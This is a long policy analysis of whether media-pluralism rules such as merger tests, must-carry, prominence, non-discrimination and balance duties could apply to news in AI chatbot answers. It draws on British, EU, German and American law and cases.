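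The government extended the merger test to online news sites, but not to intermediaries. It announced the change in May 2025, and the draft orders were debated in July (Parallel Parliament, 2025). By the time of the Telegraph case, Nandy was already referring to "news media" instead of newspapers. Ofcom had recommended a change of this kind in 2021. According to Wiggin's *Media mergers regime*, a law firm note, Ofcom wanted the test to cover anyone who creates news but did not recommend including intermediaries. Ofcom repeated its earlier advice in its November 2024 review and made no new recommendations. It has since published research on how people find news online, including the headline study, but that does not change the merger test.

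The government's consultation excluded aggregators because they lack "editorial control". Lansley (2025), in *The Future of News (Communications and Digital Committee Report) Debate*, quotes the proposed definition, under which a publisher has editorial control if it is responsible for what the material contains, how it is presented and the decision to publish it first. Google News fails this test because it neither commissions the articles it republishes nor decides to publish them first. The government also feared that a law covering intermediaries would apply to a very large number of companies. Lansley, a Conservative peer, answered that the law could be limited to aggregators that choose and rank the news. For example, human editors pick Apple News's top stories.

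An AI answer fits the definition better than a Google News page does. The system commissions no reporting, but it writes new text and determines how to present it. OpenAI could reply that no editor approves the text. A court might accept either argument, but its decision would change little in practice, because the test applies only to mergers and AI companies have been signing contracts instead.

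### Article 22 of the European Media Freedom Act

Since 8 August 2025, Article 22 of the European Media Freedom Act has required each EU member state to have a plurality test for media mergers, separate from the ordinary competition review. The test applies to mergers that could significantly affect media pluralism and editorial independence. National authorities have to consider the effect on public opinion and on the variety of media available, taking account of the online environment and the companies' other businesses. They also consider safeguards for editorial independence and whether the companies could survive without the merger.

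Article 22 goes further than the British test in one respect, because it covers mergers that involve either a media company or an online platform that provides access to media content. If OpenAI bought Le Monde, French authorities would have to consider the effect on ChatGPT's answers as well as on the newspaper. But Article 22 sets no threshold and leaves the detailed rules to member states, so its effect will depend on how well each state implements it.

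### Whether a licence is a form of control

Article 22 takes its definition of a merger from EU competition law, which requires a lasting change of control. Control means being able to exercise decisive influence over a business, and a contract can confer it. Under the European Commission's guidance, a copyright licence can count only if it is exclusive, at least in one territory, and transfers a business that earns revenue. An ordinary display licence is not exclusive and transfers no such business. Le Monde can still sell the same articles to Meta and Perplexity, and has done so.

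British law sets a lower threshold, "material influence" over a company's policy, which can arise from commercial agreements as well as shares. In 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI, but it found no merger to investigate because Microsoft had not gained a higher degree of control. An AI company that provided much of a publisher's income might come close to having material influence over it.

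Licensing contracts seem to give AI companies some leverage over large publishers, but hardly control. News Corp's contracts with OpenAI and Meta are worth up to about $100 million a year, a little over 1% of its annual revenue of roughly $8.5 billion. A local newspaper with thin profits would be in a weaker position, though few have contracts.

An AI company could also influence a newspaper by means other than payment. When Ofcom examined an earlier bid for the Telegraph, it considered both the buyer's incentives to influence the news and its ability to do so. Regulators could ask the same questions about an AI company that licenses a newspaper's content. The company has some incentive to discourage hostile coverage of itself, and it would be more able to do so if the newsroom ran on its software, as OpenAI hopes its partners' newsrooms will. But this influence would mostly affect what newspapers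 publish, while the concern about AI answers is which newspapers the company uses, a choice it makes without controlling any of them.

### What a rule for AI answers would count

A structural rule needs a quantity to limit, and the four obvious candidates give very different pictures:

| What the rule counts | What current figures show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| News outlets an AI company owns | Close to none | Misses licences, ranking and summaries |
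| Licences an AI company holds | 14 better-known partners for OpenAI | Fewer licences could mean fewer sources |
| One outlet's citation share in an AI product | 27–41% for the leading brand in IPPR's British test | The outlet doesn't control its share |
| People who use the AI product for news | 10% a week worldwide, for all chatbots together | Includes people who also read other news |

Ownership is the easiest factor to measure but the least informative. The nearest case to common ownership of an AI company and a news publisher may be Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and a major shareholder, who personally owns The Washington Post.

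Capping the number of publishers an AI company can license would be counterproductive. A television company that buys more stations leaves fewer for its competitors, but several AI companies can license the same publisher unless one of them has an exclusive deal. If anything, a regulator worried about viewpoint diversity should want OpenAI to sign more publishers.

Citation share comes closest to measuring the concern. If a regulator applied Germany's 30% line to IPPR's results, every product except ChatGPT would exceed it. But the German sanctions fall on the company with the large audience, which here would be the BBC or the Guardian. The BBC blocked Perplexity's crawler but still appeared in its answers, so any duty would have to fall on the AI company, which chooses the sources.

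Counting users would show when an AI company has become important enough to regulate. No chatbot accounts for close to 30% of news use today. A sensible rule might combine the last two rows by examining an AI product's citation shares only once a certain number of people use it for news. That rule still wouldn't cover the content of the answers.

### Whether a cap would lead to worse sources

The main objection to capping citation share is that the replacement sources may be worse. If a cap cut the BBC's share of news links in AI Overviews from 41% to 25%, Google would have to link to other outlets instead. In the Hamburg study, asking ChatGPT for a broader mix of sources also brought in hyper-partisan and non-existent sites. The available alternatives are also weaker than the press as a whole, because reputable newspapers are especially likely to block AI crawlers.

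This objection is serious, but it applies mostly to a badly designed cap. Britain has plenty of reputable outlets besides the BBC, and a rule could count only outlets that belong to a press regulator or meet similar standards. But someone must then keep the list, which gives the state or its regulator a say in which news is respectable. The summary of the UK Parliament report warns against government-endorsed quality marks for news, and the same worry applies here.

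An AI product could also easily meet a cap without changing the text of its answers. If it shows 100 news links and 41 go to the BBC, adding 64 links to other outlets brings the BBC down to 25% (41 ÷ 164). A cap on each answer would cause a different problem, since sometimes only one newspaper has covered a story.

Germany's presumption is a better model than a hard cap because crossing its threshold starts an investigation and leaves the company a choice of remedies. A broadcaster that carries regional programmes and gives airtime to independent producers can have up to five percentage points deducted from its audience share. Similarly, an AI company over a threshold could have to explain its reliance on one outlet or make room for others, without cutting links to a good source. Regulators would need the company's data on answers to real users, since tests like IPPR's are too small to justify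 a sanction.

### The Associated Press and the cable channels

Bans on exclusive supply address a different problem, where a distributor can't get material that its competitors have. The leading American case involved the Associated Press, a cooperative owned by more than 1,200 newspapers in the early 1940s. Members could not share its news with non-members and could make it very hard for a competitor to join. If a member in the same city objected, an applicant needed a majority vote of the members and had to make a large payment, which would have been more than $1 million for a New York newspaper. The Chicago Sun's application failed, and the government sued.

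In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that these rules broke antitrust law. The Associated Press argued that the First Amendment protected it. Justice Hugo Black answered that the amendment assumes the public needs information from "diverse and antagonistic sources" and gives publishers no right to combine to keep others from publishing. Under the Court's narrow remedy, the cooperative could still set conditions for joining, but not ones that considered whether an applicant competed with a member.

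The ruling concerned competitors acting together, so a single newspaper that sells its articles to only one AI company would usually be within its rights. A closer parallel would be a licensing collective that sold to some AI companies and refused their competitors.

In 1992 Congress restricted exclusive supply in cable television, where cable companies owned many popular channels and could withhold them from competing satellite services. The programme access rules prohibited most exclusive contracts between cable companies and the satellite-delivered channels they had a stake in, and barred those channels from discriminating unfairly on price and terms. The FCC renewed the ban on exclusive contracts twice and let it expire in 2012. Since then it has judged complaints case by case, with a presumption against exclusive deals for regional sports channels that cable companies own.

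These rules applied only where a cable company and a channel had common ownership, so a channel that no cable company owned could still sign an exclusive contract. If copied directly, the rules would cover almost no AI news deals, but they would matter if an AI company bought a publisher, as the Lords committee imagined.

### Whether any AI news deal is exclusive

No AI company or news publisher seems to have announced an exclusive deal, and many publishers, including the Associated Press, have sold to several buyers. The contracts are secret, however, and could give one buyer earlier access to new articles or a format that others can't use. A leaked 2024 OpenAI presentation offered publishers priority placement in ChatGPT, but the offer did not stop them from dealing with others.

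A publisher can also create exclusivity without an exclusivity clause, by licensing one AI company and blocking the rest, so that only one chatbot can use its articles directly. The New York Times, which licenses its work to Amazon while suing OpenAI, shows how this can arise. Only a duty to license would help OpenAI, because a ban on exclusive clauses would not stop the newspaper from declining to sell.

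Exclusivity would have mixed effects on diversity. Suppose ten newspapers sign exclusive deals with two chatbots, five with each. People would then need to use both chatbots to get answers that could draw on all ten newspapers. Without exclusivity, each chatbot could draw on all ten, but if both rank them in the same way, they may both rely on the same three. People who depend on one chatbot have the most to lose from exclusive deals.

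## Must-carry, prominence and non-discrimination rules

A company can narrow the news people see without owning an outlet or signing an exclusive deal, by leaving some outlets out or making them hard to find. Must-carry rules require cable operators to transmit certain channels. Prominence rules require television makers and programme guides to show certain services where viewers can easily find them. Non-discrimination rules forbid search engines and social networks from systematically disadvantaging journalistic outlets. Lawmakers wrote all of these rules for companies that pass on other people's work, whereas an AI answer system writes its own text.

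### The American cable rules

The 1992 law that restricted exclusive supply in cable television also introduced must-carry. A cable system with more than 12 channels had to set aside up to a third of them for local commercial stations that asked to be carried, and more for local public stations. Congress feared that stations dropped by cable would lose viewers, then advertising, and finally close, leaving less television for the roughly 40% of households that still relied on an aerial. Cable operators had a motive to drop local stations because the two competed for local advertising.

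Turner Broadcasting, which owned CNN, and other cable companies sued over the must-carry rules. In *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court agreed that an operator choosing its channels is exercising free speech, much as an editor does. In 1974 the Court had struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. It treated cable differently because a cable operator controls the wire into the home and can shut out competing speakers, while a newspaper cannot stop its readers from buying another one. The must-carry rules also favoured stations because they broadcast over the air, regardless of what they said. Such a law can stand if it serves an important interest and doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary. The Court sent the case back for evidence that stations were at risk.

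The Supreme Court upheld the must-carry rules in 1997 by five votes to four, partly because the burden had proved light. Operators had met their obligations from spare capacity 87% of the time, and 94.5% of cable systems had not dropped any programming. The stations that gained a place took up 5,880 of roughly 500,000 cable channels nationwide, or 1.18%. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented in both 1994 and 1997. In 1994 she argued that favoring local and diverse programming is a preference based on content, which the government needs a much stronger reason to impose.

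Article 114 of the European Electronic Communications Code lets EU member states require networks to carry specified radio and television channels if a significant number of people use those networks as their main way of receiving them. The requirement must be proportionate and serve a clearly defined public aim. In a 2007 case about Belgian cable, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a government may not automatically give must-carry status to every channel a private broadcaster runs.

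AI answers would fail the European test today, because so few people rely on chatbots as their main source of news.

### A hundred channels and five links

Suppose a country gives 20 news outlets a right to carriage. A cable system with 100 channels can reserve a third of its channels and carry all 20 outlets. An AI answer with five links that reserves a third of them has room for only one outlet. If the system rotates that link evenly, each outlet appears in one answer out of 20, so someone who asks five news questions a week would see each outlet about once every four weeks.

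The comparison makes AI answers look more cramped than they are, because a sixth link takes up almost no space. Space in the text is scarce. If a 150-word answer has to give 30 words to an outlet's account, it has a fifth less room for everything else, compared with the 1.18% that weighed in favour of the cable rules.

Deciding who gets the right would also be harder. American stations hold broadcasting licences, so a list of them already existed, but newspapers in most democracies need no licence. A cable channel fills its place all day, while a newspaper can contribute to an answer only if it has covered the subject. The right would have to depend on having published a relevant article, and somebody would have to decide which articles are relevant.

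"Carried" could mean at least four things in a paragraph of text:

| Meaning | What the AI company must do | How a regulator could check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetched | Retrieve the outlet's article | The company's logs or the outlet's own server logs | The model ignores the article |
| Cited | Link to the article | Count links in a sample of answers | The link supports nothing in the text |
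| Named | Credit the outlet in the text | Search the text for the name | The answer misreports the article |
| Given space | Report the outlet's account or argument | Code the arguments in article and answer | The regulator ends up judging content |

A right to be fetched would be the easiest to enforce but would achieve little, since ChatGPT cites only a small part of the pages it fetches. A right to be named would demand more of AI companies than a right to a link, because they name sources less often than they link to them. Only the last row deals directly with viewpoint diversity, and it comes close to a duty to present particular views, which belongs under balance rules.

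The bottleneck argument is weaker for AI than for cable, because a reader who distrusts ChatGPT can open a newspaper's website instead. It is somewhat stronger for AI Overviews than for ChatGPT, because they appear to people who only wanted a search engine. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court does not require a bottleneck to justify intervention. MOM Deutschland (2025) quotes the court as saying that a larger number of broadcasters does not by itself bring quality and variety, and that the economics of networks and platforms favour concentration.

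### Prominence for public service channels

British law has long required electronic programme guides to give the public service channels prominent positions, which is why BBC One is channel 1 or 101 on most televisions. The Media Act 2024 extends the principle to smart TVs and streaming devices. Their makers will have to include the public service broadcasters' designated apps, such as BBC iPlayer and ITVX, and give them an appropriate degree of prominence. The broadcasters must offer the apps, and Ofcom enforces both obligations.

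The Act does not cover news in AI answers, as Interface's *From Crisis to Renewal* (2026) points out. The BBC already led the news links in AI Overviews and Perplexity in IPPR's test, so extending the prominence rules to those products would concentrate their links further. The BBC was missing from ChatGPT and Gemini after it blocked AI companies, so a duty on it to offer its work would make more difference there than a duty on OpenAI or Google to display it. Newspapers would gain nothing from an extension, because the British rules cover only broadcasters.

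The Act's radio chapter may be a better model. It requires voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa to play a British station when a listener asks for it by name, and bars them from charging the station for this. The equivalent for AI would be a duty to use an outlet's own articles, where the outlet permits it, when someone asks what that outlet has reported. This wouldn't help people who ask for "the news", but it would be easy to check and would leave the choice of source with the reader.

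Checking general prominence would take more work. An inspector can look at a smart TV's home screen, but AI answers vary with the question, the user and the day, so a regulator would have to sample them. To check whether 20% of answers place an eligible outlet first, to within two percentage points, it would need about 1,600 independent answers from each product.

Two British proposals are related to this subject. In a July 2025 review of public service media, Ofcom called for broadcasters' programmes to be prominent on YouTube, by law if necessary, but that proposal covers only video. In January 2026, the CMA began consulting on rules that would require Google alone to rank content fairly within AI Overviews and credit publishers properly.

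Article 7a of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive allows, but does not require, EU member states to ensure appropriate prominence for audiovisual services of general interest. Interface says a review of the directive could extend this provision to AI Overviews, though Google Search does not normally count as an audiovisual service.

### Germany's rules for online intermediaries

Germany's State Media Treaty, in force since November 2020, covers "media intermediaries" with more than a million monthly users in Germany. These are services, such as search engines and social networks, that select and present other people's journalism. Section 93 requires them to publish, in understandable language, the main criteria they use to choose, sort and present content, and the weight of each. Section 94 forbids them to discriminate against journalistic outlets whose visibility they strongly influence.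 An intermediary discriminates if it systematically departs from its published criteria without good reason, or if the criteria themselves unfairly and systematically hinder certain outlets.

Non-discrimination rules address the concern about licences better than must-carry rules do, because they entitle every journalistic outlet to fair treatment instead of reserving places for a selected few. Suppose a regional newspaper complains that ChatGPT favours Axel Springer's titles because of the OpenAI contract. The regulator would first need to know OpenAI's published criteria. The "multiple factors" OpenAI cites are too vague for anyone to prove a departure from them. If OpenAI instead announced that partners rank higher, favouring them would follow its criteria, and the newspaper would have to show that the criteria were unfair.

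The regulator could then ask OpenAI to run a sample of stored questions twice, once normally and once with all contract information removed from the ranking. If Welt.de appeared in 13 of 100 answers the first time and nine the second, the contract would account for four. Another run without the partners' direct feeds would show how much those contribute. Outside researchers can't run these tests, which would settle much of what they have been unable to establish about licensed publishers. But except in obvious cases, regulators may act only on a complaint from the affected outlet. Readers who find their answers one-sided have no right to complain under section 94.

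It is doubtful whether the treaty covers AI answers, because its definition of an intermediary excludes services that combine other people's journalism into a single offering. A list of links clearly meets the definition, but a chatbot's paragraph may not. In *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen und ihre Auswirkungen auf die Meinungsvielfalt*, a report for the media regulators, Lewandowski (2025) describes AI answers as new, independent texts. He thinks they can widen the range of positions people see by summarising several sources, but lost traffic may in the long run make varied journalism unaffordable. The regulators' joint body, die medienanstalten (2026), has since recommended that lawmakers consider a separate legal category for AI-generated content.

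Enforcement is the other weakness. According to Rathke and colleagues, only about half of the leading intermediaries publish their ranking criteria or say when commercial arrangements influence content. Tobias Schmid, head of the media regulator of North Rhine-Westphalia, told the state parliament that Germany lacks enforcement more than it lacks rules (Schmid (2025), in *Stellungnahme Anhörung Landtag NRW*). Most of these intermediaries have their European headquarters in other countries, and under the EU's country-of-origin principle an online service is mainly subject to the law of the country where it is based. The Court of Justice applied this strictly in 2023, ruling that Austria could not impose general duties on a whole category of platforms established elsewhere in the EU. A case on whether Germany can enforce section 93 abroad was before the same court in October 2025.

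### The draft treaty on digital media

The German states are writing a successor in two parts. The first mostly puts EU law into effect. According to DGKorff's *Digitale Medien-Staatsvertrag* (2026), the heads of the state governments agreed on it in June 2026 and plan for it to take effect on 1 August 2027. The second is a broader reform, which the states' broadcasting commission sent to public consultation in September. Its aims include regulating providers of AI-based information systems, as taz's *Staatsvertrag zu KI-Plattformen* (2026) also reports.

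The ideas for AI go back to *Vorschläge und Optionen für ein Maßnahmenpaket zur Sicherung der kommunikativen Grundlagen* (2025), a discussion paper by officials of the Rundfunkkommission. They suggested treating some AI services as intermediaries and creating a new category for those whose output amounts to content of their own. Possible duties included naming and linking to sources, checking the plausibility of answers against reliable sources, and giving publishers a contact person. Outlets could also label their articles as reliable so that AI systems would use them more. The officials also wanted to consider wider disclosure of fees, which could expose licence contracts if lawmakers included payments to publishers.

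The most concrete rule in the consultation draft concerns feeds, such as those of Instagram, TikTok and Google Discover. Menschen Machen Medien's *Neue Regeln für große Plattformen* (2026) reports that at least one in five recommendations would have to come from outlets with "public value" status, though the states have not settled the figure. Outlets can apply for the status based on their spending on areas such as news, regional coverage and editorial staff. The public broadcasters would get it automatically, as would RTL and Sat.1, two commercial channels required to broadcast regional programmes. The states still disagree about whether to include every newspaper website that accepts the German press code. Outlets would mark their items in machine-readable form, and users could switch the quota off.

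If the states applied the same quota to AI answers, it might change very little. In the Hamburg study, public broadcasters alone made up 34.6% of the sources in ChatGPT's web version, so that version would already pass on average, though the API version, at 12.2%, might not. A quota meant to add missing voices would have to count only outlets that AI systems tend to overlook, such as local papers.

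The draft would also replace the old limit on television audiences with a test that covers the whole opinion market, including platforms and AI providers. Menschen Machen Medien's *Medienaufsicht regelt* (2026) describes a provisional threshold of €4 billion in German advertising and distribution revenue, above which the law would presume dominant power over opinion. Google's advertising revenue alone would probably exceed that. But the draft also refers to revenue from journalistic content, and if only that counts, an AI company that sells general chatbot subscriptions might have close to none. Companies could deduct a percentage for making public value outlets easy to find, which would reward prominence without requiring it. Georgios Gounalakis, who chairs the existing concentration commission, argues that revenue alone is a poor measure of power over opinion. The evidence on AI answers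 supports him, since a company's revenue does not indicate which outlets its product cites.

IO+'s *Media vs Big Tech* (2026) describes an open letter in which five German media organisations, including ARD and ZDF, demand control over the use of their work, payment for it, and guaranteed prominence for original sources in AI products. All five would benefit from these demands, so the letter is better evidence of what established media want than of what readers lack. IO+ adds that experts propose giving priority to outlets that meet the indicators of the Journalism Trust Initiative, a standard for how newsrooms work.

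### The European Media Freedom Act on platforms and devices

Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act protects media companies on very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A media company can declare to the platform that it is editorially independent, follows recognised journalistic standards and does not publish AI-generated content without human review. The platform then normally has to give the company reasons and 24 hours to reply before removing one of its posts or making it less visible for breaking the platform's terms.

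The provision would do little for a newspaper that ChatGPT never cites. It applies when a platform acts against something a media company has posted, and an AI system that picks five other articles has not removed anything. It also excludes search engines, and AI answer systems are more like search engines than like Facebook. The German officials nevertheless proposed using its list of declarations to identify which outlets deserve protection. That protection would include a ban on treating paywalled articles worse.

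Article 20 of the European Media Freedom Act gives users a right, from May 2027, to change the settings and default layout of devices and interfaces that control access to radio and television services. Manufacturers must also keep each media provider's identity clearly visible. The article covers services that offer programmes, so readers cannot use it to tell a chatbot which newspapers to prefer, but lawmakers could create a similar right for chatbots. Users would then choose their sources, which would avoid most of the arguments about who deserves prominence. The right would help only those who changed the settings.

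A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires Google to assess risks to media pluralism before it launches important new features. Interface reports that media organisations and campaign groups have complained about AI Overviews to the German authorities under this law.

### Incumbents, the state and unwilling publishers

Critics say that prominence rules protect outlets that are already strong. The German draft gives them good grounds, since it grants automatic status to the public broadcasters and two of the largest commercial channels. The media lawyer Jörg Frederik Ferreau told Menschen Machen Medien that automatic status should be a rare exception because some of these channels specialise in entertainment, an argument that resembles the Court of Justice's reasoning about Belgian cable. The campaign group Save Social wants the draft's protection of outgoing links to cover clubs,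 artists and private individuals too. Lawmakers could answer much of the criticism by basing the criteria on the share of its budget an outlet spends on local news, which may be nearly all for a small weekly and very little for a national broadcaster. The German officials suggested an above-average share as one possible criterion.

A harder problem is that someone has to decide which outlets qualify, and a government could use this power to favour friendly ones. Ferreau and the media law scholar Jan Christopher Kalbhenn both argue that the German criteria do or must ignore an outlet's politics, so a right-wing site could qualify on the same terms as any other. The Staatskanzlei Rheinland-Pfalz, the office of the state government that leads the reform, points out that the constitution and EU law both require media regulators to be independent of the state. These safeguards help but are incomplete,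 because the draft lets regulators withdraw the status for serious and lasting breaches of journalistic standards, which requires them to judge an outlet's journalism. Section 94 carries less of this danger because nobody has to draw up a list of good outlets.

Publishers may also refuse to be carried. A right to appear in answers does not help a newspaper that has blocked AI crawlers because it wants payment, and forcing its articles into answers would override its copyright. American cable law handles this problem by having each commercial station choose every three years between must-carry, which guarantees a place but no money, and "retransmission consent", under which the cable company needs the station's permission and usually pays for it. Popular stations mostly choose to negotiate, and weak ones choose carriage. The same choice for news would let a village newspaper into AI answers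 without a contract, while The New York Times would keep negotiating. But readers would not get the work of any publisher whose negotiations failed.

### Moody v. NetChoice and American limits

In the United States, the First Amendment may rule out most of these measures. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 restricting how large social media companies moderate posts. Florida's law included a kind of must-carry rule for journalism, forbidding platforms to remove or hide a sizeable "journalistic enterprise" because of the content it published. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards, and that a state may not interfere simply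 to achieve a better balance of views. She distinguished the Turner cases, where the government's aim of keeping local stations in business was unrelated to what cable operators were expressing.

A law that made ChatGPT cite more conservative or more left-wing newspapers would almost certainly fail under this reasoning. OpenAI could argue that its case is stronger than Facebook's because ChatGPT writes its own sentences. Opponents could reply that nobody at OpenAI decides what a particular answer says. The majority left open how the Constitution treats feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned in a separate opinion whether moderation by AI is still human expression. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech.

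A link-only rule modelled on the cable rules in Turner would have the best chance of being upheld. It could entitle every local newspaper that asks, whatever its politics, to a link when it has published a relevant article, without regulating the text of the AI answer. Congress would still need evidence that AI systems put local papers at risk by leaving them out. The Court upheld the cable rules after 18 months of additional fact-finding. For AI answers, the closest evidence so far is about lost clicks and concentrated citations, which does not show that papers will close.

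Even disclosure rules like section 93 are legally uncertain in the United States. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech, because the reports forced them to speak on contested subjects. A requirement to state whether contracts affect ranking would be easier to defend, because the answer is a plain fact.

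## Balance and impartiality duties

Balance duties apply to what a broadcaster says, while prominence and non-discrimination rules affect which outlets people see, so balance duties are the traditional tool that comes closest to regulating viewpoint diversity itself. Britain still has such a duty, but the United States dropped its own after almost four decades, partly because regulators came to think that it made stations avoid controversy.

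### The American fairness doctrine

The FCC set out the fairness doctrine in its mature form in 1949. Radio and television stations had to cover public issues adequately and reflect opposing views fairly. They had a lot of freedom over format and speakers, but if no sponsor would pay for the opposing view, the station had to carry it at its own expense, and if nobody offered a suitable programme, the station had to find one. A related rule gave reply time to people whose character was attacked during a discussion of a controversial issue.

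The leading case, *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), began in November 1964, when WGCB, a small Pennsylvania station, broadcast a programme in which the evangelist Billy James Hargis denounced Fred Cook, the author of a hostile book about the Republican politician Barry Goldwater. The station refused Cook free time to reply, and the FCC ordered it to provide the time. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order.

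The Court's argument rested on scarcity. If 100 people want to broadcast and there are only ten frequencies, the government has to turn 90 away or nobody will be heard. The ten who receive licences have no better constitutional claim to the airwaves than the other 90, so the government may make them share. The Court put the rights of viewers and listeners above those of broadcasters. It called the fear that stations would drop controversial subjects "at best speculative", but said it could reconsider if experience proved otherwise.

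Five years later the Court reached the opposite result for newspapers. In *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974), it considered a Florida law that entitled political candidates to a free reply, with equal space and prominence, when a newspaper attacked them. The Miami Herald had refused to print a reply from Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for the state legislature. The Court acknowledged that starting a newspaper had become very difficult and expensive, but it unanimously struck down the law. Without mentioning *Red Lion*, it reasoned that editors decide what to print and that having to give space to replies might lead them to avoid controversy. It had called the same danger speculative for broadcasters.

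By 1985 the FCC had concluded that the fairness doctrine "actually inhibits" the discussion of controversial issues, and that cable and other new outlets had weakened the scarcity argument for it. It stopped enforcing the doctrine in August 1987. Congress had passed a bill to write the doctrine into law, but President Reagan vetoed it, as Pickard (2018) recounts in *The Strange Life and Death of the Fairness Doctrine*. A federal appeals court upheld the repeal as a policy choice without ruling on whether the doctrine was constitutional.

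### Whether it discouraged controversy

The best-known evidence comes from the economists Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa, whose 1997 paper, *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, found that news and talk formats began to gain ground on other formats around 1987. Their 1998 paper, *"Chilling" the Internet?*, reports that news, talk and public affairs grew from 4.3% of AM radio formats in 1975 to 27.6% in 1995, with about 90% of the increase coming after 1987. The FCC had already relaxed other programming rules in 1981, with little effect on the amount of news and talk.

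This is decent evidence that the repeal mattered, but there are other explanations. In *Host*, the writer David Foster Wallace points out that AM music stations were losing their audience to FM, which sounded better, and that speech does not need high fidelity. But FM had overtaken AM by 1979, so this does not explain why the change came so late. Rush Limbaugh's talk show, which went national in 1988, might, because it gave struggling stations a cheap programme to copy or buy. The repeal freed FM stations too, but their share of news and talk rose only from 4.6% to 7.4% over the 20 years. The repeal probably let AM stations make a change they already had commercial reasons to make.

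The data also cover station formats, not the views aired. A station that replaces music with 20 hours a week of one host's opinions adds to the total even if no one on air disagrees. Pickard notes that much of the new talk radio was right-wing, so the repeal may have increased the amount of political speech on AM without widening the range of views on any one station.

In *Substantive Media Regulation in Three Dimensions*, the legal scholar Gregory Magarian (2008) doubts there was much of a chill. He calls the evidence "limited and anecdotal" and argues that a rule the FCC hardly enforced cannot have frightened many people. The FCC enforced the duty to cover public issues only once, against a West Virginia station that had ignored a dispute over strip mining. In 1980 it ruled against broadcasters in six cases out of more than 20,000 complaints.

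But a complaint could burden a station even if the station won. Hazlett and Sosa describe a Democratic campaign before the 1964 election that sent 1,035 letters to stations carrying right-wing programmes and obtained 1,678 hours of free airtime. One organiser later said the aim was to "challenge and harass" those broadcasters until they gave up. In California, supporters of a bottle-recycling measure wired 500 stations to demand free time if they ran the drinks industry's advertisements, and two thirds of the stations then refused the advertisements. The burden was heaviest for small stations with no lawyers, which is a warning for any balance duty that lets outsiders complain about individual items.

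The doctrine also gave airtime to people on both the left and the right who would otherwise have had none. The conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly relied on it to get coverage for her opposition to the Equal Rights Amendment.

### "Due" impartiality in Britain

British broadcasting law requires news on licensed channels to be duly accurate and duly impartial. The impartiality duty also covers other programmes on political or industrial controversy and current public policy. On the most important of these matters, Ofcom's Broadcasting Code requires an appropriately wide range of significant views, each with due weight.

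The Code defines "due" impartiality as adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme. Broadcasters don't have to divide time equally or mention every argument, so they can give a well-supported position more room than a weak one. In 2018 Ofcom found that the BBC had broken the rules in a radio interview with Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor who rejected mainstream climate science, because the presenter had not sufficiently challenged his false statements about it.

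Outside news, a broadcaster can achieve balance over a series of linked programmes, and a presenter can argue a personal view if the programme or series also includes other views.

German public broadcasters have a broader duty of internal pluralism that covers their output as a whole. In October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that people can challenge the compulsory broadcasting fee on these grounds only if the overall output has grossly failed to be varied and balanced for at least two years. They will normally need an expert study to show this. This standard protects editors from disputes over single items, but it makes the duty very hard to enforce.

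Neither country applies these duties to newspapers. Magarian explains that the American legal scholar Lee Bollinger defended that kind of split in 1976. Bollinger thought it wise to regulate one medium and leave another free, so that each could make up for the other's faults, since nobody can be sure whether regulation or the market serves debate better.

### Whether the reasoning fits AI answers

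The scarcity of broadcast frequencies is a poor argument for regulating AI answers. There is no physical limit on the number of chatbots, and no government had to turn applicants away so that ChatGPT could operate. Building a leading model is extremely expensive, but the Supreme Court decided in Tornillo that high costs and few owners did not justify a right of reply in newspapers. The Moody decision on social media supports the same conclusion. An American balance duty for chatbots would therefore probably fail in court.

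Bollinger's argument applies better to AI systems because it does not depend on scarcity. A country could leave newspapers and websites free to be partisan and require balance only from the few AI systems that summarise them. Partisan outlets would still supply the arguments, and readers who distrusted the regulator's idea of balance could read those outlets directly.

A larger difficulty is that everyone who tunes in hears the same broadcast, while an AI system writes a new answer for each person. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a proposed tax, and 500 get only arguments for it while the other 500 get only arguments against. The chatbot's total output is balanced, so it would pass a test like the German one, but each person has seen only one side. Ofcom's allowance for balance across a series of programmes would not help either, because someone who asks once gets only one answer.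 A useful duty would have to apply to each conversation.

Balance duties would be harder to enforce for chatbots than for broadcasters. A broadcast leaves one recording that any listener can complain about, but only the user sees a chatbot's answer, and they may have no idea what a one-sided answer left out. Regulators would have to sample answers, as they would to check prominence.

The rule would also have to allow for slanted questions. A student who asks for the best arguments against a tax for a school debate should get them. Someone who asks "Why is this tax such a bad idea?" may not have heard the other side, so the best response is probably to answer the question and briefly add what supporters say.

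### Two questions and three newspapers

In this invented example, a chatbot has display licences from three newspapers and uses only their articles. A user asks, "Should our city cap rents?" Two of the papers have published editorials against caps, the third has interviewed a landlords' association, and none has spoken to tenants.

The model could easily draw on its training to add a line such as "supporters say caps protect tenants", but this would be a weak, unsourced version of the case for caps that only looks balanced. The Red Lion opinion quotes Mill's view that people should hear arguments "from persons who actually believe them". The American doctrine's duty to seek out missing views would require the AI company to look beyond its licensed publishers, perhaps to a tenants' union or a local paper, and pay for the material if necessary. A balance duty could therefore widen an AI system's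 sources without mentioning licences.

Due impartiality would also require attention to evidence. Rebecca Diamond, Tim McQuade and Franklin Qian found in a 2019 study of San Francisco that rent control helped existing tenants stay in their homes but led affected landlords to cut the supply of rental housing by 15%. A good answer would report both effects and say that whether to support rent control depends partly on how much one cares about current tenants compared with people still looking for a home.

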